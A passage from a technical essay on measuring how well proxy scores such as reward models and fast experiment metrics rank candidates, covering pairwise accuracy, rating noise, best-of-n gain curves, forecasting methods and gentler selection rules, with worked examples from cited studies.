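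More data can remove some errors but not others. More users reduce the noise in an A/B test, but a drug screen can produce the same result every time and still fail to predict what happens in patients. Scannell and Bosley distinguish reliability, which larger samples can improve, from predictive validity, which is how well a test's ordering would match the true one with unlimited data. If predictive validity is the problem, the company needs a different test.

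## Measuring how reliable a proxy's ordering is

To check whether proxy scores put candidates in the right order, someone has to rate a sample of the candidates by the true objective and compare the two orders. Most of this is counting, but choosing the right sample and allowing for mistakes in the ratings are hard.

### Choose the pool and the decision first

The sample should come from the candidates that the proxy will have to rank. If a reward model will choose among answers to the same prompt, we should compare answers to the same prompt, because differences between prompts can make the proxy look much better than it is. Picking one answer, making a shortlist and training a model call for different statistics. For training, harm-aware accuracy may be more suitable than ordinary accuracy.

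The ratings used to test a proxy also have to be new, so developers can't reuse ratings that they used to train the proxy or to choose it over others. Closely related candidates should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms, used no test candidates from the same original recordings as the reward model's training data.

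Suppose a reward model has scored ten new answers to one prompt, a panel has rated each answer from 0 to 100, and the developer plans to use the answer with the highest reward model score.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 95 | 84 | 81 | 76 | 70 | 62 | 51 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Average rating | 63 | 78 | 91 | 74 | 70 | 55 | 58 | 41 | 35 | 22 |

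### Count the pairs in the right order

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) uses pairwise accuracy to compare automatic measures of translation quality, with human ratings as the standard.

The ten answers make 45 pairs. The proxy wrongly ranks A above B, C, D and E, and it reverses two other pairs, B with C and F with G. It orders the remaining 39 pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 87%. Without ties, Kendall's tau is 2 × accuracy − 1, which here is 0.73.

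Comparing two orderings requires a rule for ties. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) counts half an error when only one of the two measures has a tie. The choice of rule can matter a lot. On the 5-point scale, giving half credit for ties raises the judge Llama 70B from 50% to 71%.

### Plot accuracy against the score gap

If we sort the 45 pairs by score gap and divide them into three equal groups, we get:

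| Score gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 3–18 | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| 19–33 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| 37–77 | 15 of 15 (100%) |

With enough data, this becomes a curve showing how likely the higher-scoring system is to be better at each score gap. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) plots such curves for translation systems, using the 300 pairs of systems closest to each gap. For BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation, a gap of about 1.3 points corresponded to 70% agreement with human judgements, and a gap of about 3.5 points to 80%. The curve is less precise at large gaps because they are rare, so the 300 closest pairs cover a wider range of gaps.

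Some researchers group pairs by the true difference instead. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) reports that a language model ordered 88% of pairs correctly when their true grades were 5 and 1, but only about 61% when the grades were adjacent. This helps explain where a proxy fails, but someone choosing between two candidates knows only the score gap.

Errors on distant pairs deserve more attention than errors on close ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that when a judge gives inconsistent verdicts on two nearly equal items, the errors mostly average out, whereas errors on distant pairs tend to push an item's score consistently in one direction. In the example, the proxy scores A 25 points above E, though the panel rated E higher. This error is harder to dismiss than the reversal of B and C, whose scores differ by 3 points.

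### Repeat the test among the top scorers

Among the five highest-scoring answers, the proxy orders only 5 of 10 pairs correctly. We should expect some decline, because top scores are usually close together. We can check whether this explains the whole decline by looking at pairs with similar gaps elsewhere in the ranking. The gaps within the top five go up to 25. Twelve other pairs have gaps of 25 or less, and the proxy orders 11 of them correctly. So close scores don't explain the decline here, most of which comes from one overrated answer.

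Ten pairs from one prompt are very weak evidence, but the same comparison over several hundred prompts could show whether the proxy's errors get worse at high scores. We should choose the top group by proxy score, because choosing it by rating would leave out bad answers with high scores, which are the failures we are looking for.

### Recall and regret

Top-k recall is the share of the k truly best candidates that are among the k with the highest proxy scores. Regret is the true value lost by following the proxy instead of choosing the best candidates. For now, we can treat the ratings as true values.

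| Number chosen | Chosen by proxy | Best by rating | Recall | Average rating of chosen answers | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 0% | 63 | 28 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, B, D | 67% | 77.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | A–E | A–E | 100% | 75.2 | 0 |

The average of all ten ratings is 58.7, so the top scorer is only 4.3 points better than a random pick, while C is 32.3 points better. By using the top scorer, the developer gets only 13% of the possible improvement, even though the proxy's accuracy is 87%. But the proxy is very good at finding the better half. If someone can carefully read the three top-scoring answers and use the best one, the regret is zero, because C is among them.

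Benchmarks differ in how closely they match such decisions. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one correct answer out of four. A reward model that correctly orders 80% of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers could pass this test on only 40% of questions if each error falls on a different question, or on 80% if the errors fall three to a question. *RMGAP* (2026) reports both pairwise and best-of-n accuracy, and also checks whether the ranking changes when the prompt is reworded. The rewording check needs no new ratings and can reveal an unstable ranking, but it can't show that a stable one is right.

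### Resample candidates, not pairs

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate how much a result could vary between samples. We draw ten answers at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, recalculate the accuracy, and do this a thousand times or more. If an answer appears more than once, we leave out the pairs it makes with itself.

Drawing 45 pairs instead would treat them as independent and give a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But A is in nine of the pairs and four of the six errors, and without it the accuracy would be 94%. When we draw ten answers, about 35% of the samples leave A out and others include it several times, so the accuracy varies much more than when we draw pairs. Leaving out one answer at a time (the jackknife) gives a standard error of 9.7 points, almost twice as large.

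With many prompts, we should resample whole prompts, since answers to the same prompt may share a problem. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes soft pairwise accuracy, a variant that also accounts for how certain each comparison is. It was more stable than ordinary pairwise accuracy when there were few systems or few ratings per system.

### Even a perfect proxy disagrees with noisy ratings

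If the average ratings have a reliability of 0.7 and everything is normally distributed, a proxy identical to the true values would order only about 82% of pairs the same way as the ratings. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) therefore recommends publishing an upper bound on accuracy alongside the measured accuracy.

We can estimate the reliability if several people rate each candidate. Let w be the average variance among ratings of the same candidate, v the variance of the candidates' average ratings, and n the number of ratings per candidate. The reliability of the averages is then

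R = 1 − w/(nv).

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n ratings as nR₁/(1 + (n − 1)R₁), where R₁ is the reliability of a single rating. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how well models represent meaning, single human ratings had reliabilities from 0.245 to 0.400, depending on the condition, and averages of eight ratings reached 0.72 to 0.84. With a single-rating reliability of 0.245, a perfect proxy would order about 66% of pairs the same way as one rater and 82% the same way as the average of eight. Reaching 90% would take about 29 raters.

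A proxy's upper limit is higher than the agreement between two people. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses ratings of second-language speech from 80 trained raters. On average, two raters' scores had a correlation of about 0.4, and one rater's scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the average of all 80. A perfect proxy could reach 0.99 with that average. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about essays and adds that the gap between rater agreement and the proxy's upper limit widens as raters become noisier. A proxy can therefore be better than a typical rater and still have much room to improve.

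### Correcting for rating noise

The correction for attenuation divides the measured correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

corrected correlation = measured correlation/√R.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) describes a model that predicts how safe street images look to people. The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, while a perfect model could reach about 0.737. The corrected correlation is 0.262/0.737, or 0.355. Under the normal model, the correction raises pairwise accuracy only from 58% to 62%, so most of the disagreement came from the model rather than from the raters.

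For the ten answers, we first convert the accuracy a into a correlation using sin(π(a − ½)), which turns 87% into 0.91. If the panel's averages have a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.96 and the corrected accuracy is 91%. If their reliability is 0.7, the corrected correlation is 1.09, which is impossible.

Such values are common in small or noisy samples. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, applied a correction of this kind to 69 metrics from online experiments, and 16 of the results were above 1. He used the results only to rank the metrics. Capping the results at 1 would hide how uncertain they are.

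The correction also assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of the raters' errors. If the reward model and the raters both overrate long answers, the measured correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

Reliability also depends on the pool of candidates, so we can't estimate it on the whole pool and apply it to the top band. The true differences are smaller within that band, which usually makes the same ratings less reliable. But reliability is hard to measure within a narrow band. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes a rating scale on which nearly every voice session scored close to the maximum. The human raters agreed on most sessions, yet a standard measure of reliability was near zero because the ratings hardly varied. Dividing by the square root of such a value would be meaningless.

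Noise also affects regret, because the optimizer's curse applies to the best rating too. At a reliability of 0.9, the expected difference between C and A shrinks from 28 to about 25.

### Scoring proxies by the decisions they lead to

Companies that run online experiments often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they use a faster metric to decide whether to keep a change. They choose that metric by comparing the measured effects of past experiments on it with the effects on the slower outcome.

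Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, combines three statistics into one score:

- C is the correlation between the effects on the two metrics across experiments, rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1.
- DA is the share of experiments in which both effects have the same sign.
- FR, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the effect on the proxy has the opposite sign to the overall effect on the slow outcome.

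The total is 0.6C + 0.2DA + 0.2(1 − FR).

He tested it on two public data sets. Criteo contains 14 million records from an advertising trial, which he divided at random into 50 "experiments." He based the proxies on visits and used purchases or other conversions as the slow outcome. KuaiRec contains viewing data from 7,176 users of a video service, from which he simulated 30 experiments.

| Data set and proxy | C | DA | FR | Total |
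|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo, early starts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Criteo, early watch time | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Criteo, rebuffering rate | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| KuaiRec, early starts | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| KuaiRec, early watch time | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| KuaiRec, rebuffering rate | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.28 |

The main result is that decisions based on early starts agreed with decisions based on the slow outcome 98.4% of the time, averaged over the two data sets. The slow outcome improved in all 50 Criteo experiments and in 29 of the 30 KuaiRec experiments, and using early starts would have meant approving every change in both. Approving every change without looking at any metric would therefore have given the same 98.4%, so the result is weak evidence that early starts are a reliable proxy. A useful test needs a fair number of harmful changes,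 to show whether the proxy can detect them.

The weights are questionable too. Because of the rescaling, a proxy with no correlation still gets C = 0.5. If that proxy rises in every segment of every experiment, and every change happens to be beneficial, its total is 0.70, higher than any KuaiRec proxy in the table. One of Amudala's settings counts only fragility and ranks early watch time above early starts on Criteo, although he writes that the ranking is stable under all the weights he tried. On KuaiRec, correlation alone also favours early watch time, though that proxy's sign was right less often.

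PROXIMA's definition of fragility is also a problem, because it compares a group's proxy with the overall outcome. If a change harms one group of users and the proxy correctly falls for that group, PROXIMA counts this as a failure. Comparing both metrics within the same group, and reporting the three statistics separately, would be more informative.

All 50 Criteo experiments also test the same treatment on random groups of users, so the true effect is essentially the same in each. The correlation of 0.42 behind the first row's C therefore comes almost entirely from sampling error shared by the two metrics.

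### When shared sampling error helps

Shared error arises because a company usually measures both effects on the same customers. If the group with the new version happens to include more of the frequent shoppers, visits and profit will both look higher there, even if the change has no effect. Across experiments, the covariance of the measured effects is the covariance of the true effects plus the covariance of the errors.

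Subtracting the second part gives a better estimate of the first. Provenzano, of the online retailer Zalando, asks whether it also gives a better ranking of proxies. Here the candidates are the proxies, and a proxy's true value is how closely its true effects follow the true effects on profit.

His example has two proxies. The better one has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and a shared-error covariance of 1.0, for a total of 2.0. The worse one has 0.8 and 0.4, for a total of 1.2. The better proxy leads by 0.8 without a correction, but by only 0.2 with an exact one. The company can estimate the shared error precisely from millions of customers, but it has to estimate the total from a limited number of experiments, and subtracting the shared error doesn't reduce the noise in that estimate. If the difference between the two totals has a standard error of 0.4, the company picks the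 better proxy 98% of the time without the correction and 69% of the time with it. To reach 98% with the correction, it would need 16 times as many experiments.

The opposite can happen too. Customers who click more may also buy more, even though misleading headlines raise clicks and lower purchases. If the worse proxy had a shared-error covariance of 1.4, its total would be 2.2, and it would rank first without a correction, no matter how many experiments the company ran.

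To find out which case applied, Provenzano used 262 experiments and 69 proxies, with profit up to four weeks after each experiment as the outcome. He measured a proxy's quality by splitting the customers in each experiment in half and comparing the proxy's effect in one half with the profit effect in the other, so the errors were independent. The Spearman correlation between quality and the correlation of the shared errors was 0.65 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80), so in these data the better proxies tended to have more shared error. The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests, because 55 of the proxies are combinations of the same 14 metrics. With only those 14, the correlation was 0.50 and the interval included zero.

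He then simulated experiments with similar properties, in which the correct order of the proxies is known.

| Method | Pairs of proxies in the right order | The same with no shared error | Share of the true top five found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only for noise in the proxy | 85.4% | 80.7% | 52.3% |
| No correction | 81.7% | 60.2% | 66.7% |
| Remove shared error, rank by slope | 73.0% | 71.5% | 34.1% |
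| Remove shared error, rank by rescaled slope | 64.3% | 63.2% | 21.1% |

When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulated world, the uncorrected method did worse than all three corrections in the table, which supports his explanation. In the first two rows, the mild correction is better for the whole ranking but the uncorrected method finds more of the top five, which is why the decision has to come first.

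His result depends on how little information the experiments contained. Only about 10% of the variance in the measured profit effects came from real differences (a reliability of about 0.1), and a few experiments had so much influence that, for a typical proxy, the 262 experiments were equivalent to about ten equally influential ones. In one version of the simulation, removing the shared error was not worthwhile at this reliability even with 1,000 experiments, but at a reliability of 0.95 it was worthwhile with 50.

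Error shared by a proxy and the outcome, as when both are measured on the same customers, can help in choosing a proxy but still distort the test of that choice. Provenzano ranked the proxies on half of the experiments, then used the other half to measure the average effect on profit of the changes each proxy would have approved. For the uncorrected method, the correlation between the ranking and this profit effect was 0.56 when the approvals and profits came from the same customers, but only 0.25 when they came from different ones. With separate customers, the order of the methods closely matched the order in the simulation, although no method's difference from the uncorrected one was statistically significant.

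### Checking the high scorers separately

Kong and colleagues studied a case in which high scores can be misleading. For each starting situation, a robot arm had five possible sequences of actions, one of which was in its training data. A video model generated a video of each sequence, and a reward model scored the video. The researchers also ran every sequence in a simulator and calculated its actual quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

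In 384 test situations, the reward model ordered 57.8% of pairs correctly and picked the best of the five sequences 33.1% of the time. It replaced the existing sequence in 310 situations, and the replacement was worse in 219 of them. Average quality still rose from 0.444 to 0.460, because the 91 improvements added more in total than the 219 losses removed. The best choices would have averaged 0.487, so the reward model achieved 37% of the possible gain. When it scored videos of the actual runs, it picked the best sequence 50.5% of the time, so many of its mistakes came from the imagined videos.

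The researchers then trained a second model, the auditor, to recognize severe overestimates, which they defined as sequences with a predicted quality of at least 0.58, an actual quality of at most 0.42 and a difference of at least 0.20. Of the 310 replacements, 23 (7.4%) were severe overestimates. By definition, all 23 were among the 142 replacements with a predicted quality of at least 0.58, so the higher rate in that group (16.2%) doesn't show that high scorers are less trustworthy.

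A better test is whether the auditor can distinguish severe overestimates from other high-scoring sequences. Given one of each, chosen at random, it assigns the higher risk to the overestimate 73% of the time. The figure is 77% over all 310 replacements, but that partly reflects the auditor's ability to detect high scores.

Kong and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 111 of the 310 replacements. Choosing those with the lowest risk gave 58 improvements and 53 losses, while choosing those with the largest predicted advantage gave 47 improvements and 64 losses. Their standard rule, which requires a minimum advantage and a low risk, also made 111 replacements and left average quality almost the same as without the auditor. But robots trained on the resulting data succeeded in 76.3% of attempts, compared with 74.8% when the rule had no risk limit.

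They also tested the method on recorded videos of a real robot. Out of 60 selected runs, the number that completed the task without a collision or similar fault rose from 35 to 42. This is encouraging, but 60 choices across three tasks is a small sample.

### Candidates unlike the ones rated

These statistics describe only the rated candidates and others drawn in the same way. Suppose a panel rates 300 random answers and finds no worthless answer with a very high score. Such answers could still make up as much as 1% of the population, since a sample of 300 would miss them about 5% of the time. At that rate, if they score highest, best-of-100 would choose one 63% of the time. Rating the answers that best-of-100 selects is therefore more useful than rating more random ones.

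Training can also produce answers that the original model would almost never have given. Ratings of the original model's answers, however many there are, cannot establish how reliably the proxy ranks these new ones. The same limit applies to an auditor, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may need new feedback when the robot's model or the candidate actions change.

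## Forecasting the true gain as selection gets stronger

A single accuracy figure describes all the candidates together, but high scorers are more likely to be selected. If we draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score, its percentile p in the score distribution (as a fraction from 0 to 1) has density n·p^(n−1). The table shows which part of the score range the winner comes from.

| Answers drawn | Bottom half | 50th to 90th percentile | 90th to 99th percentile | Top 1% |
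|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 17% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 56% | 10% |
| 100 | 0% | under 0.01% | 37% | 63% |

Best-of-2 results depend mostly on candidates with middling scores, while best-of-100 results depend almost entirely on the top 10%. A proxy can be good in one part of the range and bad in another, so to choose n, a developer needs the gain curve, which is the change in average true value at each strength of selection.

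### One rated sample for every n

OpenAI describes a way to measure this curve that uses the same ratings for every n, which is better than running best-of-n many times for each n and rating the winners. We draw N candidates, rate them all, and rank them by proxy score from 1 (lowest) to N. Any n of them picked at random are equivalent to n fresh draws, so we can average the winner's true value over every possible group of n.

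The candidate with rank k wins a group if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, this happens in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) groups. If no scores are tied, the estimate is therefore

average true value of best-of-n = Σ G_k · C(k−1, n−1)/C(N, n),

where G_k is the true value of the candidate with rank k.

Suppose five candidates, from the lowest proxy score to the highest, have true values of 20, 50, 40, 80 and 60. For n = 2 there are ten pairs. The lowest scorer wins none of them, and the others win one, two, three and four. The estimate is

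(1 × 50 + 2 × 40 + 3 × 80 + 4 × 60)/10 = 61,

compared with 50 for a random pick. The same five ratings give 64 for n = 3 and n = 4, and 60 for n = 5, so the estimated curve rises and then falls.

The estimate for n = 5 depends on one candidate. In general, if true values vary about equally across the score range, the estimate is roughly as precise as a plain average of N(2n − 1)/n² ratings. With a sample of 1,000, that is about 190 ratings at n = 10 and only about 20 at n = 100.

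Low scorers have almost no weight when n is large, so rating them adds little. For n = 100, a developer could score 10,000 candidates with the proxy and rate only the top 500, which have more than 99% of the weight. Because the weights are unequal, those 500 ratings would give about as much precision as 200 equally weighted ones. If the developer will choose among answers to the same prompt, they have to do the calculation within each prompt and then average the results over prompts.

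### A forecast from two numbers

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proposes a forecast called PACE for gentle optimization. In the paper's example, a developer has 300 rated items and wants to know whether generating 1,000 new candidates and optimizing them against a reward model is worth it.

PACE models optimization with the reweighting that is best under a KL penalty, which multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(tM), up to a constant. Here t is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty, so more of the probability moves to high scorers as t grows. If d is the KL divergence from the reference distribution, then for small d

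gain in average true value ≈ A√d + Bd.

To derive this, let Z be the proxy score in standard deviations from its average, let G′ be the true value minus its average, and let E[ ] denote an average over the reference distribution. Let s be t times the standard deviation of M. As s increases, the average true value rises at a rate equal to the covariance of G and Z in the current, reweighted distribution. Expanding both the gain and the divergence in powers of s gives

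gain = E[G′Z]·s + ½E[G′Z²]·s² + …

d = ½s² + ⅓E[Z³]·s³ + …

Solving the second line for s gives s ≈ √(2d) − ⅔E[Z³]·d, and substituting this into the first gives

A = √2 · E[G′Z]

B = E[G′Z²] − ⅔E[G′Z]·E[Z³].

A is √2 times the correlation between score and true value, multiplied by the standard deviation of the true values. If the correlation is 0.5, the first term gives a forecast gain of 0.22 standard deviations at d = 0.10.

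B describes how the gain curve bends. Its first part is positive if candidates with extreme scores, high or low, are better on average than the rest. The second part adjusts for skewness. If high scores are spread out in a long tail, the same t produces more KL divergence, so a given divergence allows less reweighting.

When score and true value are jointly normal, both parts of B are zero. Reweighting then shifts the distribution without changing its shape, so A√d is exact at any selection strength. The correlation and the spread of true values are then enough to forecast the entire curve.

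In other cases, two proxies with the same correlation can have different curves. Suppose that on each of the three proxies below, a quarter of candidates score −1, half score 0 and a quarter score 1. All three have the same correlation with true value and the same overall spread of true values, and A = 1 for each.

| What the proxy separates | Average true value at scores −1, 0 and 1 | B | Forecast gain at d = 0.10 | Exact gain at d = 0.10 | Gain if only top scorers remain |
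|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three levels equally | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Bad candidates from the rest | −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Good candidates from the rest | −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.5 |

The differences are modest at d = 0.10, but under strong selection the third proxy produces three times the true gain of the second. The formula isn't meant for such strong selection. At d = log 4 (about 1.39), where only top scorers remain, it would forecast a gain of 1.87 for the third proxy, but the true gain is 1.5.

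Ratings bunched near the top of a scale tend to make B negative. If average true value rises linearly with the score, B equals ⅓E[G′Z]·E[Z³], which is negative when the scores have a long tail on the low side. Once most of the probability is on candidates that share the top score, the proxy cannot separate them.

### Tests on summaries, translations and stories

Choi and colleagues tested the forecast on items that several people had rated. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of news articles, which five crowd workers and three experts rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The other sets contain translations from the WMT competitions, scored by the errors that raters marked, and machine-written stories from OpenMEVA. In most tests, the proxy was one rater's scores and the true value was the average of the other raters' scores. In another test, the proxy was GPT-4o's scores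 for the summaries.

For each proxy, the researchers estimated A and B on a random 30% of the items, then compared the forecast with the actual gain from reweighting the other 70%. They repeated this with 50 random splits. The table shows the average error at d = 0.10, in the units of each rating scale.

| Items and proxy | Actual gain | Error using A and B | Error using A only | Error using reliability only |
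|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The reliability-only forecast uses the spreads of the true values and the scores, and assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of true value. For GPT-4o, the forecast's error was more than twice the actual gain, so a forecast of no gain would have been more accurate. When the researchers shuffled the proxy scores at random, A and the actual gain both fell to about zero on average, but the reliability-only forecast stayed high.

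Most of the forecast comes from A. B typically contributed only 1–13% of it, though including B reduced the error at d = 0.10 by 8–44%. B is also hard to estimate. Its confidence interval included zero in 25–53% of the splits, depending on the data set. When the researchers gave 1% of the stories extremely high proxy scores, the new estimates of B no longer correlated positively with the original ones. With heavy-tailed scores, e^(tM) has no finite average, so the expansion fails for much the same reason as a KL penalty.

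The formula was no more accurate than reweighting the 30% sample and reading off its gain. Averaged over five values of d, the error for the human-rated summaries was 0.0119 with the formula and 0.0117 with direct reweighting. The formula's advantage is that a developer can use A and B to explain why a curve has its shape. A developer who only wants a forecast can use the rated sample directly, much as OpenAI's estimator does for best-of-n.

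These tests are also fairly easy. The 30% and 70% samples could include summaries of the same article or translations by the same system, and reweighting existing items doesn't produce new ones. When the researchers applied coefficients from the summaries to the translations, the forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no gain, but estimating A and B partly from rated translations reduced the error by about 40%.

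### A trained model gained about half as much

Training may not move probability in the way that PACE assumes. To test this, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. For each of 968 prompts, the proxy, a Skywork reward model, scored eight answers, and they used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. A different reward model stood in for the true value.

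They estimated A and B from 32 answers to each of 99 prompts. To measure the gain, they took 32 fixed answers to each of 200 other prompts and reweighted each answer by how much more or less likely training had made it. They did this for ten saved versions of the model whose average KL divergence was at most 0.10.

At an average divergence of 0.040, the trained model's true score rose by 0.021. This was about 55% of the 0.038 gain PACE had forecast and half of the 0.042 gain from the ideal reweighting at the same divergence. The forecast's average error was 0.017, only slightly smaller than the 0.021 error from assuming no gain.

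A likely reason is that training also changes probabilities in ways unrelated to the proxy score, which adds to the KL divergence without adding to the gain. So two methods can reach the same divergence with quite different gains, as OpenAI also found when it compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n. The experiment is small, with one language model, no human ratings and no newly generated answers in the evaluation, but it gives some reason to treat PACE's forecast for training as optimistic until someone has measured the shortfall for the training method being used.

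### Best-of-2 is already outside the tested range

The main tests of PACE cover only very mild selection. They stop at d = 0.10, the divergence produced by discarding the lowest-scoring 9.5% of candidates. Best-of-2 has a nominal divergence of 0.19, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs typically reached about a hundred times the tests' upper limit.

Best-of-n also weights candidates differently, multiplying the probability of a candidate at percentile p by n·p^(n−1), so the weight depends on the candidate's rank and not on its raw score. To compare the two, Choi and colleagues calculate each candidate's exact chance of winning, including ties, and then the KL divergence of the resulting distribution. This calculation requires only proxy scores, not ratings. But it puts only the strength of selection on a common scale, and two rules with the same divergence can still have different gains.

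They did this for 191 combinations of items and proxy, with 11 values of n from 2 to 64. Of the 2,101 results, only four had a divergence of 0.10 or less. All four were for best-of-2 with an expert's ratings as the proxy, where 85–89% of the summaries shared the top score. If 87% of candidates share the top score, best-of-2 raises their share only to 98%, a divergence of 0.09. For these four, the formula forecast an average gain of 0.27, and the actual gain was 0.25. But this wasn't a real forecast, because the researchers estimated A and B from the same items.

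The rank-weighted estimator is therefore the better choice for best-of-n, because it does not assume mild selection. PACE is more suitable for gentler selection rules. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such rule, best-of-Poisson, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, where N is 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. At μ = 0.9, the rule draws 1.9 answers on average and has a divergence of about 0.09.

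Best-of-Poisson is also very close to exponential reweighting by score percentile. For the same average percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher. PACE's formula should therefore describe Best-of-Poisson well if A and B are estimated using percentiles as the proxy scores.

### Stopping at the peak

If the estimated curve rises and then falls, the simplest response is to use the n at its peak. Let g(p) be the average true value of candidates at percentile p. The average true value of best-of-n is then the integral of g(p)·n·p^(n−1) from 0 to 1. Its slope with respect to n is

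∫ g(p) · (1 + n ln p) · p^(n−1) dp,

and at a peak this is zero. The factor 1 + n ln p is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Raising n therefore moves probability from candidates below this percentile to candidates above it. At n = 10 the dividing line is the 90.5th percentile, and at n = 100 it is the 99th. The curve peaks when the candidates gaining probability are, on a weighted average, no better than those losing it.

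Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds this point from a sample with both proxy scores and true scores. It relies on their theorem that the curve has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, but that claim is too strong. For example, suppose candidates between the 40th and 60th percentiles of proxy score and between the 98.75th and 99.25th are worth 1, and all others are worth 0. The average true value is 0.21 at n = 2, 0.05 at n = 10, 0.19 at n = 100 and 0.08 at n = 300, so the curve has two peaks.

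The proof uses a result about functions that stay fixed as n changes, but applies it to a function that changes with n. The best-of-n curve has at most one peak if g rises to a single peak and then falls. Without that assumption, an algorithm that looks for a zero slope could stop at a lower peak or a trough. It is safer to calculate the curve at every n that the ratings can support.

The optimizer's curse also applies to choosing n, so it is better to choose n on some prompts and measure its gain on others. When several values of n give almost the same result, the smallest takes the least compute and relies least on the very top of the score range, where ratings are scarce.

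There are other ways to choose a stopping point besides using ratings of the candidates. The curves fitted by Gao and colleagues imply a peak once the curves' constants are known, and Karwowski and colleagues' rule uses a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

### What theory guarantees for best-of-n

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* examines how much best-of-n can lose when the proxy misorders a share ε of candidate pairs. It measures success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than a fresh answer from the same language model, with a tie counting as half. It compares best-of-n with any other policy for the same prompt.

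Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. If a share ε of random pairs is in the wrong order, at most a share nε of the comparisons between the selected answer and a fresh one can be. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate is therefore at most

nε·log(1/ε) + the share of the other policy's answers that n draws are likely to miss.

Increasing n raises the first term and lowers the second. With the best n, this guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any method that uses only the language model's answers and their proxy scores.

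But the guarantee is weak for ordinary proxies. A pairwise accuracy of 87% means ε = 0.13, so nε exceeds 1 at n = 8. The shortfall in win rate can never be larger than 1, so at that point the guarantee rules nothing out. It covers the worst case, in which the errors concentrate on the answers that selection favours. Best-of-n may do much better in practice, but pairwise accuracy alone can't guarantee it.

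Win rate also ignores how much better or worse an answer is. A slightly worse answer and a disastrous one each count as one loss, and a small ε does not guarantee a small loss in average true value. Huang and colleagues used average true value in an earlier analysis and found that best-of-n was not optimal even with the best n. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success and of the proxy's error. If a few terrible answers would do most of the harm, average true value is the more relevant measure.

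### Selecting less sharply

A developer can choose less strictly among the n answers instead of reducing n. In soft best-of-n, each answer's chance of selection is proportional to e^(λM), where λ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one text. They set the true score equal to the proxy score except among the highest-scoring summaries, where the true score fell as the proxy score rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. They also found peaks in the true score with small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, where they had not built in the failure.

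Another option is to pick at random from the top fraction q of the n answers. No answer then becomes much more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection, however large n is. The bound on the shortfall in win rate contains ε/q instead of nε, plus a term of about 1/n, so drawing more answers doesn't loosen it.

In the earlier example of a hundred answers with a worthless top scorer, best-of-10 gave an average true value of about 82, and best-of-100 about 36. With many draws, a random pick from the top tenth averages 85.5, because nine tenths of the picks have true values from 91 to 99. This benefit depends on choosing q well. If q is too small, the rule again selects mostly the worthless answer, and if it is too large, the rule gives up much of the possible gain.

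### When to abstain

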